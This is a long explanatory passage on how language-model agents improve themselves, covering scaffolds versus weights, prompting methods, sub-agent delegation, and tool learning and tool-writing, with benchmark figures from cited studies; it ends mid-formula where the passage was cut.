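# How language-model agents improve themselves: reflection, tool use and automated prompt optimisation

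## The parts of an agent that can be improved

A language-model agent is a computer program that carries out a task in steps and uses a language model to choose each step. The model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set during training and then usually leave unchanged. The prompt normally contains standing instructions, often with a few worked examples, followed by the conversation so far, including the user's question.

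Researchers call it self-improvement when part of an agent changes without a person rewriting it by hand, and the agent's later work gets better. Most methods change the text and code around the model and leave its weights as they are.

### One small repair

Suppose a shop uses a short program to work out delivery dates. A programmer has written tests that each run the program on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. One test fails because the program returns 2 March 2028 for an order placed on 28 February with two-day delivery. The right answer is 1 March, since 2028 is a leap year. The programmer asks a coding agent to fix the program.

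A language model only produces text, so ordinary code has to open files and run tests for it. That code first assembles a prompt from the programmer's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools, which in this case can read a file, edit a file and run the tests. The model replies with a request to run the tests, written in an agreed format. The code recognises the format, runs the tests, appends their output to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now contains the error message, and the model's next reply requests the file with the date arithmetic. The model then requests an edit, and the code makes it and runs the tests again. This time they all pass, the model writes a plain message to the programmer instead of a tool request, and the loop stops.

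Commercial agents work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) describes the company's coding agent. Each turn of conversation can include many rounds of model output and tool use, and always ends with an ordinary message to the user. This message signals that the agent has stopped, but the result the user wanted is usually the edited code. When the user writes again, OpenAI's software puts the whole earlier exchange, including tool calls, back into the prompt. The agent seems to remember the conversation because the model processes all of it again each time.

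### The model and its scaffold

Everything in that story apart from the model belongs to the scaffold (many papers say "harness"). A developer, or the agent itself, could try to improve any of these parts:

| Part | Its place in the delivery-date repair | A change that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers behind the model's skill at reading code | More training on successful repairs |
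| Prompt | The standing instructions and the request | A new line: "Run every test before finishing" |
| Tools | The commands for reading, editing and testing | A command that lists every place where the program handles dates |
| Memory | Notes that survive from earlier jobs | A note that this shop's code counts months from zero |
| Control code | The loop that calls the model and stops it | A rule that the loop cannot end while a test still fails |

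*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ*ₜ is the model's weights and *Σ*ₜ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, written *Σ*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *g*ₜ). The survey classifies the field first by whether the weights or the scaffold changes, then by the kind of signal that drives the change.

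Retraining an agent's model is slow and expensive, but its effects hold across many kinds of task. An edit to the scaffold around the model takes effect at once, a person can read it, and undoing it may only require restoring an old text file. A typical problem with retraining is that it can make the model worse at things it used to do well. Scaffolds typically fail because they fill up with false memories or come to depend on a tool whose behaviour has since changed.

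Experimenters often change only the weights or only the scaffold so that they know what caused a gain. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for instance, the weights and the scoring stay fixed while the model proposes small edits to its own scaffold. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both the weights and the scaffold. The paper's list of an agent's parts includes routine code, such as the code that passes each tool request to the right handler and the code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. If the extraction code had a bug, the agent would lose marks for correct answers.

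Other surveys divide the agent differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers what changes, when it changes and how. The parts that can change are the model, context, tools and architecture. Context includes both prompts and memory because both end up as text in the model's input, but the survey treats how to word an instruction and what to store, fetch or forget as separate problems. Skills, which are reusable packages of written procedure, don't fit into any single category. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a saved change that could be stored in a prompt, a tool, a memory entry or even the weights.

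The usual alternative to scaffold methods is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. A program acts and receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. For the coding agent, the reward might be 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise, over thousands of attempts. Ren and colleagues point out that this training changes only how the agent acts in its situation, while a new tool changes which actions are available.

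### Propose, run, score, keep

Suppose the shop has a hundred such repair jobs and wants an agent that does better on all of them. Nearly every method repeats the same loop. A proposer, often the same language model after it has read the records of earlier failures, suggests a change to the agent. The changed agent runs on some of the jobs, and a program scores the results. The method keeps the change only if the score went up.

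Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, reduce self-improvement to two parts, a proposer and a selector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, divide it into seven steps: select an existing version to work from, run it, analyse what happened, alter it, check that the altered version is valid, decide whether to admit it, and record the outcome.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a repair, together with its scoring. The *trace* is the written record of the attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool requests, the test output and any errors. The *metric* is the rule for turning a rollout into a number, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, or the share of tests that pass. A *verifier* is a program that checks a result automatically, which here means the tests. The *held-out set* consists of repairs that the developer keeps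 out of the loop to find out whether the final agent has become better at repairing programs or has only adapted to the ones it practised on. Wang and colleagues divided 89 coding tasks into 50 for practice, 19 for choosing between versions and 20 for the final test.

The proposer can learn very little from a score alone. A 0 means only that the repair failed, while the trace might show that the agent edited the right line and then stopped without running the tests. That suggests an obvious new instruction, which is to run the tests before stopping. The system in *Self-Harness* sorts the traces of failed runs into recurring patterns and has the model propose edits to address those patterns. It merges the edits that pass and logs the rest.

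*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvement loop through four components: the inputs that define the task, the agent system, the environment in which it works, and the optimiser, which makes changes by searching a set of possible agents for the one with the best score. The source of that score depends on the task. For programming, the environment includes compilers and tests, which give clear results with little effort. For work with no agreed right answer, developers often have another language model grade the output, which is less reliable.

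Clear-cut verdicts can also be wrong. The AI company Anthropic describes a run that failed an evaluation as written, although it had produced a better solution for the user. The company also runs each task several times because a model's output varies between runs.

### During a task, between attempts, across tasks

An agent can improve on different time scales. Within a single attempt, its first edit fails the test, the error message goes into the prompt, and the second edit works. Between attempts at the same task, the agent starts again with a clean copy of the program but keeps a note from the failed attempt that the fault is not in the function that prints dates. Across tasks, something from this repair changes how the agent handles next month's bug in the payroll program.

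Two well-known methods from 2023 differ in whether they work within one attempt or across several. Self-Refine has the model revise the output it has just produced, while Reflexion, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps written feedback from one trial for the next. Gao and colleagues divide methods more coarsely, into learning during a task and learning between tasks. Under their scheme, Reflexion's notes can count as learning during the task because they serve the same problem, so readers comparing papers need to check which division each one uses.

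The time scale also affects what a reported gain means, because almost any agent is more likely to complete a task if it gets more tries. With one of the two scaffolds that Wang and colleagues used, the unmodified agent succeeded on 27.4% of single tries at a set of banking tasks, but solved 54.6% of those tasks at least once in eight tries.

### Why a better answer can leave the agent no better

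The leap-year repair does not by itself help the agent with the payroll bug, because an agent's plans and intermediate notes normally vanish when the task ends, and the next job starts from the same weights and scaffold. Gao and colleagues therefore require a self-evolving agent's updates to come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour. The agent must also have some way of exploring or learning on its own initiative, though they do not exclude early methods that meet these conditions only partly.

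A lasting change may still be a bad one. A stored lesson such as "check for leap years first" would help with dates but waste time on nearly every other task. Wang and colleagues looked for this sort of trade-off in sixteen evolved agents, produced by four methods on two scaffolds and two sets of tasks, with the same model throughout. They ran every task eight times. All sixteen agents solved some tasks that the original agent never had, and failed every run of some that it had solved. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points while the agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover is probably luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight tries about 43% of the time. Even so, the average clearly leaves out many gains and losses on individual tasks.

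Chance also affects which changes an improvement loop keeps. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 candidate skills for difficult command-line tasks, measured the quality of each over many repeated runs, and then checked how often the usual selection rules picked the better of two. The rules were right between 45% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. A loop that uses such rules keeps candidates that scored well by luck, so the recorded score can rise without the agent improving. The true differences between candidates on this benchmark are small, and a large improvement would be detectable despite the noise, but many of these methods offer small improvements.

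Skills get worse when models rewrite them without running and scoring them. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills without trying them on tasks or getting any judgement of the result. Every model they tested did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and on one benchmark the average drop after thirty rounds was 15 points.

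In a stronger sense of self-improvement, a gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "recursive" for this sense and warn that repeated optimisation does not establish it. An agent could repeat the loop a hundred times without getting better at proposing changes. The paper also reports studies in which systems, in limited settings, improved how they make later updates.

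### Four lines of work and two questions

Research on improving agents developed along four lines. In self-prompting, an agent writes the instructions, plans or examples that a person would otherwise have written for it. In tool learning, an agent learns to call outside programs correctly and, in some systems, to build new ones. In self-reflection, the model reviews its own answer, or the trace of a failed attempt, and uses the criticism to try again. In prompt optimisation, an algorithm tests many wordings of a prompt against a metric and keeps the best.

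The boundaries between these four lines of work are less clear than their separate names suggest. A criticism that the model writes after a failed repair is self-reflection, but if it is kept as a standing instruction, it becomes part of the prompt, and an optimiser can test it like any other instruction. It is an open question whether the four are becoming one method.

The other question is how far these methods reduce the human role. This has long been difficult. In the early 1980s EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove the bad rules, as Ren and colleagues recount. In the delivery-date example, a person wrote the tests and so decided what counts as a correct repair before the agent did anything.

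*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) arranges recent work by how much of a system's human-made setup is open to change. In the first stage, agents adapt to one another. In the second, the tasks and feedback change along with the agents. In the third, the procedure for making changes can also change. The survey presents this last stage as a possibility to explore, and Gao and colleagues likewise call full autonomy an aspiration rather than the norm.

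*Agentic Evolution*, a Microsoft survey of roughly 300 papers, gives the most specific account of where people still matter. It sorts studies by which part of the agent changes, how a change becomes permanent, and whether people take part in selecting changes. Systems that ran without people had their strongest reported results on tasks where a deterministic verifier, independent of the agent, could check the work. Without such a verifier, agents that relied on their own judgement or on stand-in scores improved less with each round and sometimes got worse. The survey concludes that reliable improvement on these tasks seems to depend on human judgement, which current systems get only rarely and in small amounts.

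## Agents that write their own prompts and plans

Self-prompting works because a language model's output can become part of its next prompt, where it influences what the model writes just as a user's instruction would.

### Reasoning on request

The simplest form is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Each piece of text a model produces depends on everything before it, so the model can use results it has already written down in later steps. The first version, from early 2022, required a person to write several worked examples for each kind of task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect with the single sentence "Let's think step by step."

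Their method calls the model twice. Suppose the question is how many parcels a courier has left after starting with 48, delivering a third of them in the morning and delivering ten more in the afternoon. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence, and the model continues with something like "A third of 48 is 16. 48 − 16 = 32. 32 − 10 = 22." The second prompt repeats all of this and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with 22. Kojima and colleagues call the second prompt self-augmented because it includes the model's own text.

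With a GPT-3 model of the time, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. Prompts with eight hand-written examples scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

Developers now train models to reason in this way, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and many models do it unasked. In 2025 a group at the Wharton School began testing common prompting advice. Its first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), showed that small changes in prompting or scoring could greatly change a model's measured performance. The second, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that models built to reason gained little or no accuracy from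 chain-of-thought prompts and took longer to answer. The group also told six models to act as experts, which produced no consistent gain on graduate-level questions, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared four other techniques on GPT-4o-mini, an older model without built-in reasoning, and found that none was consistently best across six sets of questions.

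The benefit of asking a model to think step by step depends heavily on its training. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, by 14 points, but raised that of Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, by only about 2. Hand-written examples, the best method in 2022, now lowered scores. Mathstral scored 83.8% with the question alone and at most 74.2% with the examples. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract such a model by imposing a style and format that differ from its own.

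Step-by-step reasoning can be useful even when prompting for it brings only a small gain. Researchers usually measure the gain against a direct answer, which they get by asking the model for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their working anyway. The team therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening words of the answer into the model's reply and stopping the model after 16 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 2.7 points higher with step-by-step prompting than when asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one.

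The difference comes almost entirely from reasoning that the model does without being asked. When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max still gave long replies to 79% of the questions. If those replies are as accurate as step-by-step answers, and the short ones only as accurate as forced answers, then asking for reasoning can help only with the remaining 21%. The expected gain is therefore (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured. Reasoning still improves the answers, but the instruction to reason adds little. The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

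### Follow-up questions and actions

A model may know that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and know when she was born, yet answer wrongly when asked when the author of *Frankenstein* was born. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right but their combination wrong, and finds it in newer models too. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the gap did not shrink as models in the GPT-3 family grew, because recall of single facts improved faster than the ability to combine them.

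Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, in which the model writes out the intermediate questions and answers them one at a time. Suppose the question is how old the author of *Frankenstein* was when the book came out. The model writes "Follow up: Who wrote Frankenstein?" and answers it, does the same for her date of birth (30 August 1797) and the book's publication date (1 January 1818), and ends with "So the final answer is: 20." A model that recalls only the years might subtract 1797 from 1818 and answer 21. Because each intermediate question is labelled "Follow up:", code can also treat it as a tool request and send it to a search engine. Self-ask beat chain-of-thought prompting by a few percentage points on three sets of multi-step questions.

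ReAct (short for "reason and act") extends the idea from questions to actions of any kind. In the version that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used for answering questions, the model alternates between a thought, which only adds text to the prompt, and an action, such as a search, whose result is called an observation. The same question might run like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
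|---|---|---|
| I need the author and the publication date. | search[Frankenstein] | Novel by Mary Shelley, first published on 1 January 1818 |
| Now I need her date of birth. | search[Mary Shelley] | Born on 30 August 1797 |
| Her birthday was in August, so she was still 20. | finish[20] | |

Yao and colleagues write the enlarged set of choices as *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions that affect the outside world and *L* is the set of all possible texts. The agent that repaired the delivery-date program follows the same pattern, and its actions are running tests and editing files.

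On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Google's PaLM model completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that had actions but no thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40.0% and 30.1%. ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA failures and attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures, but none of ReAct's, to invented facts or reasoning. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors, which included loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

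Researchers disagree about how much of the gain came from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt that performance. People had written separate examples by hand for each of ALFWorld's six task types. If the critique is right, the early agents depended more on human prompt-writing than the idea of self-prompting suggests.

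### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, two hobby projects tried to give the model only a goal, without examples. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, started with an objective and a first task, by default "Develop a task list." The script built a prompt from the first task on the list, the objective and the results of related earlier tasks, and the model carried out the task. A second prompt had the model propose new tasks based on the result, and a third had it reorder the list. The script then repeated the process with the new first task.

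AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, asked the user to give the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. At each step the model returned its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The user had to approve each command unless they had switched on "continuous mode".

Both projects became famous within weeks, but they seldom finished substantial work. If asked to open an online shop for bicycle parts, BabyAGI might create the task "research competitors". The original script had no web access, so the model would write a plausible account of competitors from memory, and later tasks would build on it. AutoGPT could search the web, but prompts at the time held only a few thousand words. Once earlier steps dropped out of the prompt, the agent could easily repeat them.

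Neither BabyAGI nor AutoGPT had a reliable way to check whether it had succeeded. BabyAGI's loop contained no test of whether the objective had been met, so it ran until the user stopped it. AutoGPT had a command for declaring the job complete, but the same model that had done the work decided when to use it. The repair agent, by contrast, had a test that still failed after its first attempt and passed once the program worked.

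Without such a check, small error rates compound quickly. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single failure ruins the job, the agent completes an *n*-step job with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a twenty-step job about 36% of the time and a fifty-step job about 8% of the time. To complete a twenty-step job 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% reliability at each step.

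The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. If a check instead catches four out of five mistakes and the agent retries each of those steps once, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and all twenty steps succeed about 79% of the time. The check more than doubles the success rate without any change to the model. Newer models make fewer mistakes at each step and can more often recover from them, which is why current agents can complete much longer jobs than AutoGPT could.

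### A lead agent and its sub-agents

In the current form of self-prompting, a lead agent divides a job into parts, writes a prompt for each part and gives it to a sub-agent. The sub-agents work separately, often at the same time, and return short reports for the lead agent to combine. Each sub-agent starts with its own nearly empty context window, so the pages it reads don't fill up the lead agent's.

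Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a multi-agent system for searching the web. On the company's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the companies among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

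Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show that delegation would beat a single agent using the same number of tokens.

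People also had to teach the lead agent how to delegate. Early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers rewrote the lead agent's prompt so that every sub-agent received an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also added rules for how much effort to spend, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact.

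*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office-type tasks, with and without sub-agents. Most of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, solved more tasks with sub-agents, usually at a higher cost. Kimi K3's success rate rose by 10.2 points while its cost fell. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved fewer tasks with sub-agents and cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 93.5% of the tasks that the benchmark labelled as not needing them.

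Ding and colleagues also gave a DeepSeek model the ideal division of labour for each task. It succeeded about as often as a single agent. Its scores on the tasks it solved imply about 13% fewer steps at roughly three times the cost, so good delegation improved speed but little else in this test. Elsewhere in the study, the delegating setup did better in 625 cases, but the lead agent had done the whole job alone in 305 of them, so those gains did not come from sub-agents.

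What a lead agent gives its sub-agents can matter more than whether it uses them. One task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build a server that runs a language model, and scores them by income per hour of chip time. When the test required sub-agents, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave its sub-agents substantial work and a chip to test it on. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its sub-agents small patches and no chip, and it kept its original basic design, although it had rebuilt the central software when working alone. These figures compare individual runs, so the exact amounts could easily change.

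Models also delegate when it doesn't improve their results. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, almost five per task, but scored within a point of its result in another scaffold. Combining sub-agents' reports is also difficult. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded lead agents on dividing up a job, assigning the parts and merging the results, and merging consistently scored lowest.

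### The goal and the stopping rule

A lead agent can write dozens of prompts that no person reads, but they all derive from a person's request. BabyAGI endlessly generated its own tasks to pursue a one-line objective that the user had typed in. Anthropic's lead agent chooses what to investigate to answer the user's question.

People also decide when the agent must stop. Yao and colleagues capped ReAct at seven steps on HotpotQA after finding that more steps did not help. In the *MS-Eval* tests, a run ended normally when the agent declared the task done or replied without a tool call. Otherwise the software stopped it after 100 steps, two hours or six repetitive tool calls in a row. Such limits would have ended BabyAGI's endless runs, but they don't show that the work is right. Neither does an agent's declaration that it has finished, so *MS-Eval* scored the results against separate criteria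 for each task.

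## Learning to call tools and to build them

In the ReAct experiments, people wrote examples into the prompt to show the model how to search. Developers have since trained models to call tools, so a short description is often enough for a model to use a new one. Agents can also write their own tools, although many of these tools gave wrong answers in 2026 tests.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model produce its own training examples. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. For each tool, they wrote a prompt containing a few ordinary sentences with calls to the tool inserted.

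Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The warehouse shipped 1,250 parcels, and 350 of them, or 28%, arrived late." The method finds places where the model, having read the examples, assigns a high probability to starting a call. One such place is just before "28%", where the model might write `Calculator(350 / 1250)`. Software then runs the call and returns 0.28. A filter keeps the call only if this result makes the following words easier to predict. Finally, the researchers insert the remaining calls and their results into the original texts and train the model further on these texts, a step known as fine-tuning.

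The filter relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss, and a token that it thought unlikely adds a lot. For a call at position *i*, the loss is

*L*(*z*) = −Σₜ *w*ₜ log *p*(*x*ᵢ₊ₜ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₊ₜ₋₁)

where the *x*'s are the tokens of the original sentence and *z* is any extra text in front of it. The weights *w*ₜ fall from 1/3 for the next token to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss without the result, either with no call at all or with the call alone, whichever is smaller. The filter keeps the call if

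*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

for some threshold *τ*. The version with the call alone is there because a question can give away its own answer. Asking "Is Paris the capital of France?" makes the word "Paris" more likely whatever the tool returns.

For the parcel sentence, suppose that the call changes only the probability of the token "28":

| Text in front of the sentence | Probability of "28" | Loss on "28" | Loss × 1/3 |
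|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| The call without its result | 6% | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| The call with its result | 75% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The other tokens contribute equally in all three cases and cancel out, so the reduction is 0.94 − 0.10 = 0.84. This call would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0. In practice, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 994.

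The filter mostly kept sensible calls. A query for the length of the Nile, placed just before the text stated it, reduced the loss by 2.08. But a Wikipedia search prompted by the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!" reduced the loss by 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a pop song.

After fine-tuning, Toolformer could call tools while writing. It scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% on three sets of arithmetic word problems, compared with 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% when tool calls were switched off. GPT-3, about 25 times as large, scored no higher than 19.8% on any of them. Search helped less. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Toolformer scored 48.8%, while GPT-3 scored 65.9% without any tools.

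Schick and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the model's inability to rephrase a search that returned nothing useful. They allowed only one call per question, and because the method sampled each training call independently, the training data contained no examples of one tool's output used as another tool's input. The model could not have made the delivery-date repair, which required using the error message to determine which file to open.

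### Function calling and shared protocols

Toolformer's five tools were fixed when training ended. Function calling, which OpenAI offered to developers from June 2023, moved the list of tools into the prompt, where the developer describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The shop might offer a tool named `delivery_date` that takes an order date and a number of days. The model's maker has already trained it on many examples of well-formed calls, so the model can reply with the tool's name and suitable inputs. The developer's code then runs the tool, as in the delivery-date repair. Adding another tool means writing another description, with no retraining.

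Each application still needed its own code to connect to each service, so connecting five applications to twenty services could take a hundred pieces of code. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. Under MCP each service runs a small program, called a server, which lists its tools on request and carries out calls to them. The five applications and twenty services now need 25 pieces of code, one each.

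*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents an MCP tool as *t* = ⟨*η*, *φ*, *δ*⟩, where *η* is the name the model uses to call it, *φ* lists the inputs with their types and limits, and *δ* describes in ordinary language what the tool does. Software can check a call against *φ*, but the model has only *δ* to judge when the tool is worth using, so a vague description can make a tool ineffective even if it works perfectly.

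### Learning from results when to use a tool

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate examples of good tool use. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that supervised methods often depend on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks whose answers a program can check.

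Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small models this way to use a search engine. The model reasons in text and, when it wants information, writes a query between two markers. Software runs the query, inserts three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and lets the model continue. The model can search again or give its answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, with nothing for searching well. Training maximises

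E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* D(*π* ‖ *π*ref)

where *r* is the reward for rollout *y* on question *x*. The second term is a penalty, with strength *β*, that grows as the model *π* drifts away from its starting version *π*ref.

Training normally adjusts the probability of every token in a rollout according to the reward. Here some of those tokens were retrieved from Wikipedia, and adjusting them would train the model to write encyclopedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the retrieved text from the calculation, which raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

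They compared the trained model with other uses of Qwen2.5-7B, the open model they had started from:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 18.1% |
| Search when prompted to (two methods) | 20.6% and 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before answering | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 43.1% |

A model prompted to run its own searches used them badly and did worse than one given the results of a single automatic search. During training, the model also learned to search more often, although it was not directly rewarded for searching. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, also without demonstrations of the reasoning.

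*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to running code. Training began with a short supervised round on written solutions to mathematics problems. A model had replaced the hand calculations in these solutions with code and its output, and the researchers kept only those that still reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no bonus for code that ran.

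On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, the original 32-billion-weight model scored 26.7%. It scored 40.9% after supervised training with code, or 40.0% after reinforcement learning on text alone instead. Reinforcement learning with code raised the score to 67.0% in 400 training steps, while the text-only version took 1,080 steps. Most of the gain came from practising with the tool. Answers also became about 40% shorter, because a few lines of code replaced long written calculations.

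The code also helped because, when a program failed, the software returned the error message to the model, which began to correct its own code during training. Tools generally both extend what an agent can do and return external feedback, which is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model. The agent can use this feedback as evidence when it revises its work. Toolformer used tools only to extend what the model could do, because its single call left no chance to act on a bad result.

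General-purpose models now come with these skills. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, scored 56.6% with web search and a Python interpreter on DeepSearchQA, whose questions require collecting many facts from the web. It scored 49.9% on FinSearchComp, which tests financial research, and 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives these scores as a baseline for an agent that writes its own tools.

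### Agents that write their own tools

A tool can be a short program, so a model that writes code can make one. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), an expensive model writes a general Python function from three worked problems. It tests the function on further problems and uses any error message to try again. It then packages the function with examples of how to turn a question into a call, and a cheaper model uses the package from then on. According to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024), cheaper models with tools made by GPT-4 performed about as well as larger models on the six kinds of task tested, including scheduling meetings.

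Building a tool saves money only if the tool is used often enough. If making it costs *M*, answering a question directly costs *d*, and answering it with the tool costs *u*, the tool breaks even after *M*/(*d* − *u*) uses. For example, a $2 tool that cuts the cost of an answer from five cents to one cent breaks even after 50 uses.

*CREATOR* (2023) instead aimed to separate the general method from the details of a problem. Given three equations in three unknowns, for example, the model first writes a tool that solves any such system, then decides how to call it with the actual numbers. If the program fails, a final stage corrects it.

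More recent agents write tools while working on a task. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent of about a hundred lines of code that could only run shell commands. They told the agent that it could save scripts and use them as tools. After every step, they briefly prompted it to consider whether a new tool would help.

One of the scripts the agent wrote edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't there. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, reports success even in that case, so an agent can believe it has fixed a bug when nothing has changed. Another script, which someone designing a general coding agent would be unlikely to include, turned a library-catalogue format into readable text so that the agent could inspect the test files.

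On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, tool writing raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 70.6% to 75.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 74.2% to 77.4%. A smaller experiment on 50 of the problems suggests that the reminders matter. Claude solved 62% without tool writing, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned it, and 76% with a reminder after each step. The difference between the last two results is only six problems, so the true effect of the reminders could be much smaller.

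Weaker models did not benefit. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%. The model failed to understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, keep them in a library that grows while the agent answers scientific questions. The agent splits a question into steps and searches the library for a tool whose description is close enough to each step. If it finds none, it writes one and checks that the code is valid, runs and makes sense for the subject. It then breaks the tool into smaller functions, adds those that don't duplicate existing ones, and removes rarely used functions once the library exceeds 500. The stated goal is to maximise

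Σₜ (1[problem *t* solved] − *λ*|*L*ₜ|)

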